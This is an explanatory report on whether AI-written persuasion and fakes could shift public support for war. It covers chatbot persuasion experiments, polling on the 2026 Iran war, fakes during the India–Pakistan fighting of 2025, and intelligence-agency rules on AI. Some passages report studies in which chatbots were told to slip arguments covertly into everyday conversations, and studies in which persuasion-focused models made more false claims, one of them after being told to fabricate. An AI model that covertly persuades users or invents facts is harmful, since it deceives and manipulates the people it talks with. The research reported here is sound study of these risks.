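An assessor should also subtract the effect the campaign would have had without AI. AI's contribution is the full 13 points if nobody would otherwise have held the conversations, but only 4.6 points, its lead over elite debaters, if those debaters would have held them instead.

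### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience and could tell the chatbot to slip an argument into everyday conversations. Velez and colleagues tested this by building their own chatbot service and recruiting 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, some participants were randomly given a version that argued against their view of basic income whenever it could naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had the openly persuasive conversation at the end.

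Eight weeks of covert arguments moved support for the $1,500 payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

Part of the reason was that many participants with the covert version never heard about basic income. The researchers had expected nearly all of them to, but after five weeks only a third had. They then showed all participants an economic news story and some suggested topics, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end.

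Even among people who heard the argument, the effect was less than a fifth as large as in the open conversation. A passing mention is probably a weak argument. The sentences that named basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't seem to help. The researchers used earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

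A covert campaign about war would have fewer chances to persuade people than this one. Only 0.7 per cent of conversations on the service concerned the war in Iran, so someone who had ten conversations a week would bring it up about once every 14 weeks. A company could instruct its chatbot to mention the war more often, but people would be more likely to notice. Participants already rated the covert version as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. They may have been more alert than ordinary users, since they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

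### The chatbot study on US defence spending

One experiment measured opinion on the military budget, a topic closer to war. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to rate defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), before and after they exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot. One chatbot argued for more spending, one argued for less, and one had instructions to stay neutral.

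The average rating rose by 0.18 points among the 115 people who talked to the pro-spending chatbot. It fell by 0.44 among the 99 who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts and by 0.25 among the 122 who talked to the neutral one. In the researchers' own tests, only the pro-spending chatbot produced a significant shift compared with the neutral one. The difference between the neutral chatbot and the one that argued for cuts could easily be chance, although the researchers' summary says that both persuasive chatbots produced significant shifts.

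The gap between the pro-spending and neutral groups was 0.43 points, or about 6 points out of 100. More than half of it came from a drop in support for spending among people who talked to the neutral chatbot. That chatbot is a fair comparison for measuring the effect of the persuasive instructions. But if ratings would have stayed the same without any conversation, the pro-spending chatbot raised support by less than 3 points out of 100.

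These results cover 336 of the 514 people recruited. The researchers excluded the other 178, more than a third, because of connection errors, too few messages or an unfinished survey, and don't say how many came from each group. If people who disliked the pro-spending chatbot's arguments were more likely to quit, those who stayed would have been easier to persuade. If the exclusions removed a third of each group, and the chatbot would have had no effect on those people, the gap would shrink from 0.43 to about 0.29.

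The researchers' most striking claim is that many people moved away from the chatbot's position when it clashed with their values, which they call a backfire effect. They report it for 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the pro-spending chatbot. But 32 is also the number of liberals in that group whose rating didn't change at all. The shares who changed their ratings give a clearer picture:

| | Raised rating, pro-spending chatbot | Raised rating, neutral chatbot | Lowered rating, pro-spending chatbot | Lowered rating, neutral chatbot |
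|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 37% | 13% | 11% | 13% |
| Moderates | 40% | 32% | 30% | 11% |
| Conservatives | 48% | 26% | 12% | 17% |

Liberals were no more likely to lower their rating after the pro-spending chatbot than after the neutral one. Many had started near the bottom of the scale, though, so some could have become more opposed to spending without their ratings showing it. The pro-spending chatbot also increased the share of people who raised their rating about equally among liberals and conservatives, which is evidence against the idea that it worked only on people who shared its values. Moderates may have reacted against it, since 6 of 20 lowered their rating, compared with 2 of 19 after the neutral chatbot, but these groups are small.

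The evidence of backfire among conservatives is also weak. Twelve of 35 raised their rating after hearing the case for cuts, but so did nine of 35 after talking to the neutral chatbot.

Some participants did resist in a weaker sense. About half of the liberals kept their rating after hearing the case for more spending, and some argued fiercely. One told the chatbot that the world needed more love than weapons. People who keep their opinion reduce a campaign's average effect but don't reverse it.

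An assessor should be careful about applying even the 6-point figure to a war. The researchers told the pro-spending chatbot to argue from fiscal conservatism, and participants' replies mention jobs and technology as well as security. Someone can also support a larger army while hoping it is never used. Participants rated spending on "national security" separately, and the three chatbots made no significant difference to that rating. If the conversations had made people more afraid of foreign enemies, it probably would have changed too.

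### What personal targeting adds

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a conversation made AI only slightly more persuasive, whereas many warnings about AI propaganda assume that a message written for one person will be far more persuasive than a generic one. They tried three methods: giving the model a participant's opinion and reasons for it, training models on such information together with details such as age and party, and using the same data to choose the most persuasive replies. On average, personalising added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point.

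Targeting adds little because people mostly respond to the same arguments in similar ways. Suppose a message about children's safety moves parents by 9 points and everyone else by 8, while a message about the economy moves parents by 8 and everyone else by 9. If half the population are parents, sending everyone the same message moves average opinion by 8.5 points, and sending each person the more effective message moves it by 9. Targeting could achieve much more only if the wrong message had little effect or moved people in the opposite direction.

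Targeting may help more on some issues than on others. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which targeted and untargeted messages both moved opinion on basic income, but only targeted messages clearly moved opinion on an immigration policy. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for a war.

Choosing whom to target may matter more than tailoring the wording. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings from their 2025 experiments, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points on people in general and 26.1 points on people who had disagreed at the start. A campaign that could find its opponents and get them talking would therefore gain far more than one that tailored its wording, but opponents are also the people least likely to click on its advertisement.

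### Persuasion and false claims

Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying facts, or statements that look like facts. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot became much less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts. In the 2025 British experiments, telling a model to focus on providing information raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

Telling models to concentrate on information also made some of them less accurate. About 78 per cent of the checkable claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under other instructions, but only 62 per cent were under this one. In the most persuasive combination of settings, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. David Rand, a senior researcher on both projects, suspects that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

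The evidence doesn't show that lying makes a chatbot more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants also couldn't tell the two apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

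The role of facts may depend on the model. In November 2025, when Chen and colleagues told GPT-5 to rely on information, its effect fell from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17.4 to 20.3. Across all the conversations, how far people moved was strongly linked to whether the chatbot urged them to do something, such as sign a petition, but not to whether it cited sources and numbers. The researchers didn't randomly assign these tactics, though, so a chatbot may simply have urged action when someone already seemed to be agreeing.

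Readers can't tell whether a chatbot's case for war is false from how persuasive it is. Even if its claims are accurate, the case may not be fair because, as Rand points out, accurate claims can mislead through what they omit.

### From domestic policy to a crisis

Apart from the defence study, these experiments mostly concerned candidates or domestic policies that people could take their time thinking about. AI messages could be either less or more persuasive in a fast-moving crisis.

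A chatbot's effects could be weaker during a crisis because it would compete with the president, television news and worried relatives, which would increase the amount of opposing messaging in the formula. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues than on basic income. Once party leaders have taken sides on a war, many voters may be as hard to persuade as Americans were about Trump and Harris.

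Early in a crisis, though, people may have no opinion to defend, since few voters have a settled view of a border dispute between two countries they rarely think about. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A single invented story about missiles raised Russians' support for force by 32 points, far more than most of these conversations changed people's views. People would also ask chatbots about the crisis themselves, which would make them much easier to reach. A model that has to produce dozens of claims about an explosion three hours ago would quickly run out of true ones, and fact-checkers would have had little time to correct the false ones.

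Advocates of force might have another advantage. In their November 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues found that all four models moved people further when arguing for a policy than against it. But both policies were liberal, so the models may have been better at liberal arguments, or the conservatives in the sample may have been easier to persuade. If either explanation is right, the advantage might not extend to arguments for war.

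An assessor can at least estimate a range. Suppose AI-written posts about a border incident reach half of a country's adults the day before a vote on air strikes. In a survey, a 200-word text by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points. If the effect on people scrolling through their phones is 14 per cent as large, it averages about 0.9 points among those reached, and national opinion shifts by 0.4 points. Experts' estimates of that percentage ran from 1 to 60, which gives national shifts of 0.03 to 1.8 points. They were judging video advertisements for American political campaigns, so even this range may be too narrow. Most of the uncertainty is about how much attention people would give the posts, and a better model would do little to reduce it.

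## Judging whether public support would change a government's decision

A fake that moves national opinion by half a percentage point affects a war only if the government would have decided differently without that shift. Some decisions are close enough for a small shift to change them. In August 2013 the British House of Commons rejected a government motion on air strikes against Syria by 285 votes to 272, and the prime minister, David Cameron, dropped the plan. Seven MPs changing sides would have reversed the result. Polls showed the public opposed the strikes by about two to one, but many MPs had their own doubts after Iraq, so the vote doesn't show how much the polls influenced them.

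Few decisions to use force depend on such a close vote, but public opinion could still influence them. Leaders may need the public's consent before they act, or an angry public may push reluctant leaders into a war. Leaders may also act first and look for support afterwards, in which case opinion matters mainly to how long the war lasts. Each account predicts a different order of events:

| Account | Messages | Polls | Decision |
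|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Leaders campaign for weeks or months before acting | Support rises before the first strike | Leaders wait for support and back down if it doesn't come |
| Pressure | The press, the opposition or social media demand force while leaders urge calm | Support is high before leaders favour force | Leaders act against their own preference, or hit harder than they had planned |
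| Action first | Leaders explain themselves on the day or later | Support is low or unformed beforehand and may rise afterwards | Leaders act whatever the polls say |

Anonymous forgers would matter most if public pressure can push leaders into war, because they could create that pressure themselves. If leaders instead need public consent for a war, AI mainly helps a government that already wants one.

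The apparent order of events can mislead, because the date of a private decision usually isn't public. If Freedman is right that the governments chose their Iraq policy before they examined the intelligence closely, the Bush administration spent about seven months before the invasion promoting a decision it had largely made, although it appeared to be seeking consent first. Leaders who act against current polls may also still be responding to public opinion, because they expect support to rise after a quick victory.

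### Experiments on politicians

Most research assumes that politicians consider public opinion when they make foreign policy. Peez and Bethke point out in *Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences?* that this assumption is hard to test because researchers have little access to politicians.

In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) asked members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to consider an imagined crisis and randomly varied what they read about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it, and they expected that defying the public would badly damage a leader politically. In a separate experiment, citizens in Israel and the United States chose between imaginary parties or candidates. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic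 policy did, so voters could also influence decisions about war more slowly, by changing who is in office.

In a similar experiment on members of the British Parliament, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia also found that information about public opinion changed politicians' preferences about Britain's military presence in the South China Sea. *Atomic Responsiveness* extends the question to nuclear weapons, with a sample of British parliamentarians and of British and American government employees in policy roles. High public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It had less effect on their willingness to endorse retaliation for a nuclear attack. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), public support also affected whether participants thought their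 leaders would order a strike.

These experiments are better evidence that public opinion can matter than of how much it matters, because parliaments are small. Even if all 120 members of the Knesset took part, split into two equal groups, an experiment with a yes-or-no question could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. Researchers who find an effect in a small sample are likely to overestimate its size.

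Most legislators don't order air strikes. *Who Will Make the Decision?*, from the Israeli security think tank INSS, argues that at least the whole Security Cabinet should take part in a decision to go to war. An ordinary Knesset member answering a survey has to imagine making that kind of decision, without risking soldiers, hearing secret intelligence or getting a call from Washington. A member who says they would follow the polls might ignore them in a real crisis, or follow them even more closely if an election were a month away.

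The Knesset experiment compared a public that favours force with one that doesn't, but the earlier estimate was that AI-written posts about a border incident would shift average opinion by only 0.4 points, with a range of 0.03 to 1.8. A shift that small could create a majority for force only if the public was already almost evenly divided, and a leader reading an ordinary poll, with a margin of error of about 3 points, would not notice it.

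Politicians might respond to a false impression of public opinion. Heaton describes research at the University of East Anglia in which British politicians' assumptions about the media's influence seemed to shape foreign policy more than the coverage itself did. In what some call the "Daily Mail test", MPs imagine how a tabloid might present a policy before they decide on it. The research concerned overseas aid, but a minister who sees 50,000 posts calling for a military strike could similarly assume that they reflect public opinion. If AI wrote the posts, the minister would be responding to public anger that doesn't exist, and the forger would not have needed to persuade any voters. A proper poll could correct the mistake, but it takes at least a day.

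### The rally effect

Support for leaders often jumps when a crisis or war begins. The political scientist John Mueller popularised the idea of this "rally effect" in the early 1970s. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) lists some famous American cases. Jimmy Carter's approval rose by 26 points after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and George H. W. Bush's rose by 30 after the quick victory over Iraq in 1991. George W. Bush's rose by 39 points, to 90 per cent, after September 11.

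The rally effect makes it hard to tell what AI content did. Suppose 40 per cent of people support air strikes on Monday, the government launches them on Tuesday, and AI videos of enemy atrocities spread on Wednesday. By Friday, support is 52 per cent. The videos could have caused anything from none to all of the 12-point rise. Earlier crises don't provide a baseline, because some produced enormous rallies and others produced none. A poll taken between the strikes and the videos would help, and so would comparing similar people who did and didn't see the videos.

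Public support that appears only after the first strike can't have caused that strike, though leaders' expectation of it might have. A leader who expects the public to support a strike once it has happened has less reason to persuade people beforehand.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, after weeks of threats from President Trump. Polls taken before and after that date use different questions. The pre-war figures below come from the University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll's *Prospects of War with Iran* (2026) and YouGov (2026). The Reuters/Ipsos result comes from Draeger's *Iran War Currently Unpopular But Approval Hinges on Results* (2026), and the Marist result comes from Loffman's *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026). The last column leaves out people who gave no opinion.

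| Pollster | Dates | What the question was about | Support | Oppose | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland | 5–9 February | "initiating an attack on Iran under the current circumstances" | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| YouGov | 20–23 February | Using military force to attack Iran | 27% | 49% | 36% |
| YouGov | 20–23 February | Using military force to overthrow Iran's leader | 29% | 39% | 43% |
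| YouGov | 27 February–2 March | Using military force to overthrow Iran's government | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 28 February–1 March | "U.S. military strikes against Iran" | 27% | 43% | 39% |
| Fox News | 28 February–2 March | "the current U.S. military action" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Marist | 2–4 March | US military action in Iran | 44% | 56% | 44% |

Marist found that support had been fairly steady since January. Comparing only the Maryland and Marist polls would make it seem that support had doubled in a month, but 30 per cent of Maryland's respondents said they didn't know, while almost everyone in Marist's poll chose a side.

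Changing the wording of a poll question can also make opinion appear to change. Good Morning America (2026) reports that opposition in *Washington Post* polls fell from 52 to 42 per cent early in the war. The first poll asked about "President Trump ordering airstrikes against Iran", and the second left out his name. The unsure share rose from 9 to 17 per cent, while support barely moved, from about 39 per cent to 40.

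YouGov's two questions about overthrowing Iran's rulers are the closest match. Nearly 90 per cent of the people in the later poll answered after the attack had begun. YouGov reports that between the two polls, net support (supporters minus opponents) rose from +39 to +50 among Republicans but fell from −52 to −64 among Democrats and from −17 to −27 among independents. A few weeks earlier, Republican support for overthrowing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had also risen, from 44 per cent before American forces captured him to 78 per cent afterwards.

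The country as a whole did not rally behind Trump. Quinnipiac University (2026) put his overall approval at 37 per cent in early March, about the same as in early February, and *Iran Strike Poll* (Yokley) found no change either. YouGov found that approval of his handling of Iran rose from 31 to 39 per cent, but disapproval also rose, from 48 to 52 per cent, so some of the change came from people who previously had no view. Ramsay and Gallagher conclude that support peaked as the attacks began and then declined. In the *New York Times* average, Trump's approval fell from 41 per cent just before the war to 39 per cent by 7 April. Ramsay and Gallagher caution that tariffs and immigration enforcement were also hurting him, so nobody can neatly isolate the effect of the war.

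Most Americans didn't believe that Iran was about to attack them. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by Stars and Stripes (2026), 55 per cent said Iran had not posed an imminent military threat to the United States. Ramsay and Gallagher give this figure as 59 per cent, perhaps confusing it with the share in the same poll who said Trump should have asked Congress first. In a YouGov poll that offered more choices, only 25 per cent said the threat had been immediate, while 38 per cent said Iran was a threat but not an immediate one.

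Trump made the case for military action against Iran in the State of the Union address on 24 February. CBS News found that support for military action to stop Iran making nuclear weapons rose over the following days, reaching 51 per cent by 27 February, according to MEAWW's *Trump faces backlash as only one in four Americans back US strikes* (2026). That is nearly twice the 27 per cent who supported attacking Iran in a YouGov poll a few days earlier. The speech may explain part of the gap, but the CBS question also named a frightening danger and implied that force would remove it. A government that wants to claim public backing will quote the poll that mentions the danger in its question, so an editor should ask for one that leaves it out.

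The sequence best fits the action-first account. The campaign for public support was very short, consisting of one speech four days before the attack. Telhami notes in *Do Americans Favor Attacking Iran Under the Current Circumstances?* that the United States had been sending forces to the region since at least early February. After the attack, 62 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons.

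A government can start a war without majority support, at least if its own party backs it. In late February 58 per cent of Republicans already favoured attacking Iran, and by early March 84 per cent supported the military action. Both houses of Congress rejected resolutions to limit the war, largely along party lines. The government didn't need the average voter's consent, so it didn't need AI to win it. AI-generated content aimed at Republican politicians or their most active supporters might have mattered more, but there's no evidence that any did. Israel's government also went ahead without a clear majority. Levaton's *Israelis split on joining possible US strike on Iran, survey finds* describes a pre-war survey in which 44 per cent of Israelis wanted to join an American attack immediately and half wanted to act only if Iran struck first.

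Public opinion may still have limited the war later. *After midterm loss, Trump is left to weigh his next move* (Madhani, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump threatened for weeks to resume full-scale bombing once the November midterm elections were over. Three Middle Eastern officials said the administration had privately suggested that he would then have little left to lose. If he meant the threat, voters delayed an escalation, but he could also have been bluffing to hurry Iran into a deal.

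Trump's party lost the elections badly. About six in ten voters said attacking Iran had been the wrong decision, but only a third called the war crucial to their vote, while roughly half said the same of the cost of living. The two issues overlapped, since the war had raised fuel prices. Vice-President JD Vance blamed the defeat on the war. Trump largely agreed but said, "if I had to do it again, I'd do it again".

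In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just after the vote, 71 per cent of respondents, including 51 per cent of Republicans, wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the war (DeCamp 2026, *Poll*). About a week after the elections, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Trump was keeping the war at "status quo" while warning that American forces were "locked and loaded". The election no longer held him back, yet he didn't immediately return to full-scale bombing, so something else was probably restraining him as well. Oil prices may have been one reason. Brian Haggerty, a former CIA analyst, pointed to another possible reason when he said the strategic logic of more strikes was no different from a month earlier.

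### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH) cites a much stronger claim than its own about the effect of false posts. According to an analysis by The News Minute, an Indian news site, with the Alt News fact-checker Mohammed Zubair, disinformation was timed to "compel both governments to adopt increasingly belligerent stances". This is the pressure account, and the order of events gives a partial test:

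| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam |
| 29 April | Prime Minister Narendra Modi gives the Indian armed forces freedom to choose how and when to respond, according to government sources |
| 7 May | India fires missiles at nine sites, and Pakistan retaliates |
| 8 May | The Chaudhry deepfake and the Karachi port story spread |
| 10 May | India strikes Pakistani air bases, Pakistan fires at Indian ones, and both sides agree to a ceasefire that afternoon |

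The false posts that CSOH studied came too late to cause India's first strikes. Posts from the two weeks before might have added to the pressure on Modi, but CSOH's report doesn't cover them.

India's earlier behaviour suggests that it would have struck in 2025 anyway. It sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir 11 days after militants killed Indian soldiers at Uri in September 2016, and it bombed a site inside Pakistan 12 days after a suicide attack at Pulwama in February 2019. The public did not have access to convincing AI video in either year. In 2025 India struck 15 days after the attack at Pahalgam, so there is no sign that AI sped up its decision. The 2025 strikes were larger than the earlier ones, but the Pahalgam attack also killed more civilians than the earlier attacks.

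If the fakes influenced any military decision, it was most likely the decision to attack air bases on 10 May, two days after the most popular fakes appeared. But by then each side had real missiles and drones to respond to, and the fakes didn't all encourage escalation. An Indian who believed that Karachi's port was in ashes might have demanded more strikes or thought that India had already won. Pakistani commanders could check that claim by asking someone in Karachi.

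The ceasefire is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim. Both governments stopped fighting after about 100 hours, while false posts were still spreading. Some furious Indian nationalists abused the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, online, and he then locked his X account, but India kept to the ceasefire. False reports of victory may even have made it easier to stop, since both publics could believe they had won.

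A weaker version of the claim could still be true. False posts might have made one government choose a larger target or wait a few hours longer before starting talks. Showing this would require records of what officials saw and which options they considered, but CSOH collected only posts.

### Governments without free elections

Leaders who can't lose an election have less need of public consent. Russia, for example, invaded Ukraine in 2022 without first openly seeking public support. Its officials denied any plan to invade until shortly before the invasion, so they could hardly campaign for it. Approval of Putin then rose from 71 per cent in February to 83 per cent in March, according to the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. Some of the increase was probably people rallying behind their leader in wartime, and some was probably fear of giving pollsters the wrong answer, particularly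 after Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its army.

Authoritarian governments still spend heavily on persuading their citizens, because they need recruits and taxes and worry about protests. China's government has allowed some anti-Japanese demonstrations and stopped others, which suggests that it sees nationalist anger as both useful and dangerous. But where the state controls most news, it is hard to tell from polls whether the public influenced the government, because the government may have created the opinion it appears to follow.

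Many autocrats are accountable to someone. Jessica Weeks, who also worked on the Knesset experiment, found in earlier research that civilian autocrats whose own party could remove them were no more likely to start conflicts than democratic leaders, while rulers with no such check were more likely to start them. Pakistan is a mixed case, because it holds elections but its army dominates security policy. In countries like these, an assessor should ask who could remove the leader or refuse an order, and whether AI content reaches those people, because a national opinion poll would not reveal its effect on them.

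## Safeguards in intelligence agencies and governments

An official trying to talk a leader out of a war is in a stronger position when an honest threat estimate is available. After the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 to make honest estimates more likely. It required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to put someone in charge of keeping finished intelligence objective and independent of politics. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the office introduced written standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023.

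### What analysts have to show

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for likelihood, in which "unlikely" means a chance of 20 to 45 per cent and "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. Confidence depends instead on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, so an analyst can have little confidence in an estimate that an attack is 90 per cent likely. Because readers easily confuse the two, analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

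Allies don't all use the same words for the same probabilities. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets the vocabulary. American intelligence agencies would call a 42 per cent chance of an attack "unlikely", but PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) calls it a "realistic possibility". An editor who notices that British officials sound more worried than American ones should ask both for the percentage.

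The table shows how an agency could apply the main American requirements to a draft written by AI:

| What the standards require | What to do with an AI draft |
|---|---|
| State likelihood and confidence | Have a person set both. A model's "likely" is a choice of word, not a measurement |
| Separate information from assumptions | Link every factual sentence to a report, and treat any sentence without one as an assumption |
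| Consider other explanations | Repeat the analysis with the question reversed |
| Cite the most original source | Open the original and check that it supports the claim |
| Describe the quality of each source | Record the model, version, prompt and settings as well |
| Tell readers when agencies disagree | Check that the summary has kept every dissent |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | Run the new model on the old evidence, in case the software changed and the enemy didn't |

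Most of this advice on AI goes beyond the written rules, but the rules do cover citing an AI model. In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard for open-source intelligence, which comes from public or commercially available information, that treats AI tools as sources. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, this is because a model's answer can change with its version, prompt or settings, so a reader who doesn't know them can't judge or repeat the work. Federal News Network reports that the standard applies across the intelligence agencies, including to analysis that combines open and secret sources.

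Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces one of the standard's examples. It names an imaginary AI platform and gives the full prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The prompt shows what the analyst asked for, but to check the answer, a reader would also need the model's version and the National Geographic articles, because models sometimes invent citations.

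The general sourcing rules have two weaknesses in a crisis. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* allows an agency that is short of time to send out an estimate and add the full sourcing up to 30 days later. A conflict could be over by then, as the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 lasted four days. Agencies also remove the sources from any version they publish, so the public can't tell whether a claim rests on ten informants or one.

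### One warning, before and after

Suppose a language model writes this about Norland, an invented country, and a neighbouring port called Sella:

> Multiple sources confirm with high confidence that Norland will likely attack Sella within days. Norland has moved 12 missile boats to the border and ordered their crews to sea.

An analyst checks an AI-generated draft by looking up the prompt, "Find evidence that Norland is about to attack Sella", and opening every source document. The draft's "multiple sources" are two reports from the same informant and a newspaper article based on one of them. A linguist says the intercepted order could mean either "put to sea" or "be ready to put to sea". The satellite image of the boats is 11 days old.

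The analyst then starts a new session and asks for evidence that the boats are on a routine exercise. The model finds that the same 12 boats went to the same base in each of the last three Septembers. Either answer could be sycophantic, but the evidence in both is still useful. The boats would have gone to the base whether they were preparing for an exercise or an attack, so their arrival doesn't distinguish between the two. However, the image also shows crews loading live missiles, which they hadn't done in earlier years.

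Suppose the analyst initially put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, and thinks crews would load live missiles before 80 per cent of attacks and 20 per cent of exercises. Loading is four times as likely if an attack is coming, so seeing it raises the odds of an attack from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 per cent. If the analyst had wrongly counted the boats' arrival as equally strong evidence, the odds would have been 16:9, a probability of 64 per cent, and the assessment would have changed from "unlikely" to "likely".

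A version that meets the standards might read:

> Norland is unlikely (20–45 per cent) to attack Sella in the next 14 days. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends heavily on one image that is 11 days old. The image shows crews loading live missiles onto 12 boats near the border. The same boats came to this base for exercises in each of the last three Septembers, but without live missiles. An intercepted order told the crews either to put to sea or to be ready to do so. One informant expects an attack but has no direct access to Norland's plans. We assume that Norland would call up reservists before attacking, and it has not done so. If that assumption is wrong, the risk is higher. Naval intelligence disagrees with our estimate and judges an attack likely because of the live missiles. We would raise our estimate if the boats left port together or Norland closed its airspace.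 A language model wrote the first draft from 46 reports, and an analyst has checked every source used here. The annex lists the model, version, settings and prompts.

A minister could read this in just over a minute. A 31 per cent chance of an attack could easily justify moving ships out of Sella that night, but it is a much weaker case for bombing Norland's base than the first draft seemed to offer.

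### The rules on AI now in force

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive signed three days before Donald Trump returned to office, makes intelligence staff responsible for any analysis they produce with AI. They must be able to challenge and reject its output. Agencies have to audit their systems and list their models in a central registry. They must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" data, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

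Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst permitted to draft a paragraph with a free chatbot might therefore not have to disclose that use under the directive, although the citation standard could still require it.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security, on which parts of ODNI's directive depend. A framework issued alongside the Biden memorandum had barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers, and NSPM-11 contains no such rule. It also rescinds "associated guidance" without listing it, so it is unclear whether the parts ODNI borrowed still apply. Officials had until early September to issue a new policy on governing AI in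 national security systems, along with a classified annex.

The new memorandum directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay and to test that they are reliable, which it defines as performing "as required". A model could pass that test and still exaggerate threats if the requirements did not rule that out. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for lawful use.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, is more positive in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.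 He argues that the memorandum treats both speed and safeguards as requirements, but he wants Congress to write its main safeguards into law.

The law already requires the director of national intelligence to keep the agencies' AI policies up to date, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. In October 2026 the current director, Jay Clayton, also became the White House's AI "czar" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so he is now responsible both for limiting AI in intelligence and for leading the president's wider AI policy.

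Britain's general standards for intelligence assessment don't mention AI. PHIA (2025) tells analysts to record their methods, keep a fully referenced copy of each product for audit and resist any pressure to shape their findings, "deliberate or not". The duty to record methods would presumably cover AI prompts. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which includes PHIA's team, had already helped commission CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of how to present AI-derived intelligence to decision-makers.

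Australia exempts its intelligence agencies from the AI policy that binds most of its government, though they may adopt parts of it (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). ASIO, the domestic security service, has its own AI policy. It says that humans remain accountable for decisions and that it tries to evaluate its models' accuracy (ASIO, 2026). The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security provides an outside check, and began a preliminary inquiry into AI at six agencies in January 2024 without waiting for a complaint or a minister's request (IGIS, 2024).

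### Whether these methods improve judgment

ODNI has agencies grade their reports against the standards, but a well-written report can still be wrong. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, van Gelder (2019) also asks whether different graders would give a report the same score, and whether the score measures quality at all.

Evidence on the best-known structured method, the "analysis of competing hypotheses", is discouraging. An analyst using it lists the possible explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested it on 50 intelligence analysts in a 2018 study. Half had just learned the method and used it on a set of probability problems, while the others worked on them however they liked. The group using the method was slightly less accurate.

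Simple arithmetic helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. An agency could do this in a spreadsheet. Averaging ten answers from the same language model would probably help less, because the model would repeat many of its mistakes.

Training in probability also seems to make forecasts more accurate. In a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies, volunteers who took about an hour of training were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than untrained volunteers in each of four years. The questions had clear answers and deadlines, which real intelligence estimates often lack.

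Red teams, whose job is to attack the prevailing view, can make a threat estimate worse. In 1976 the CIA allowed a panel of hawkish outsiders, Team B, to challenge its view of the Soviet Union. Team B found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway, which is close to the circular reasoning Kaufmann describes. An agency that wants a red team to check for threat inflation should choose people who doubt the threat, and ideally also appoint a team to argue that the estimate is too low.

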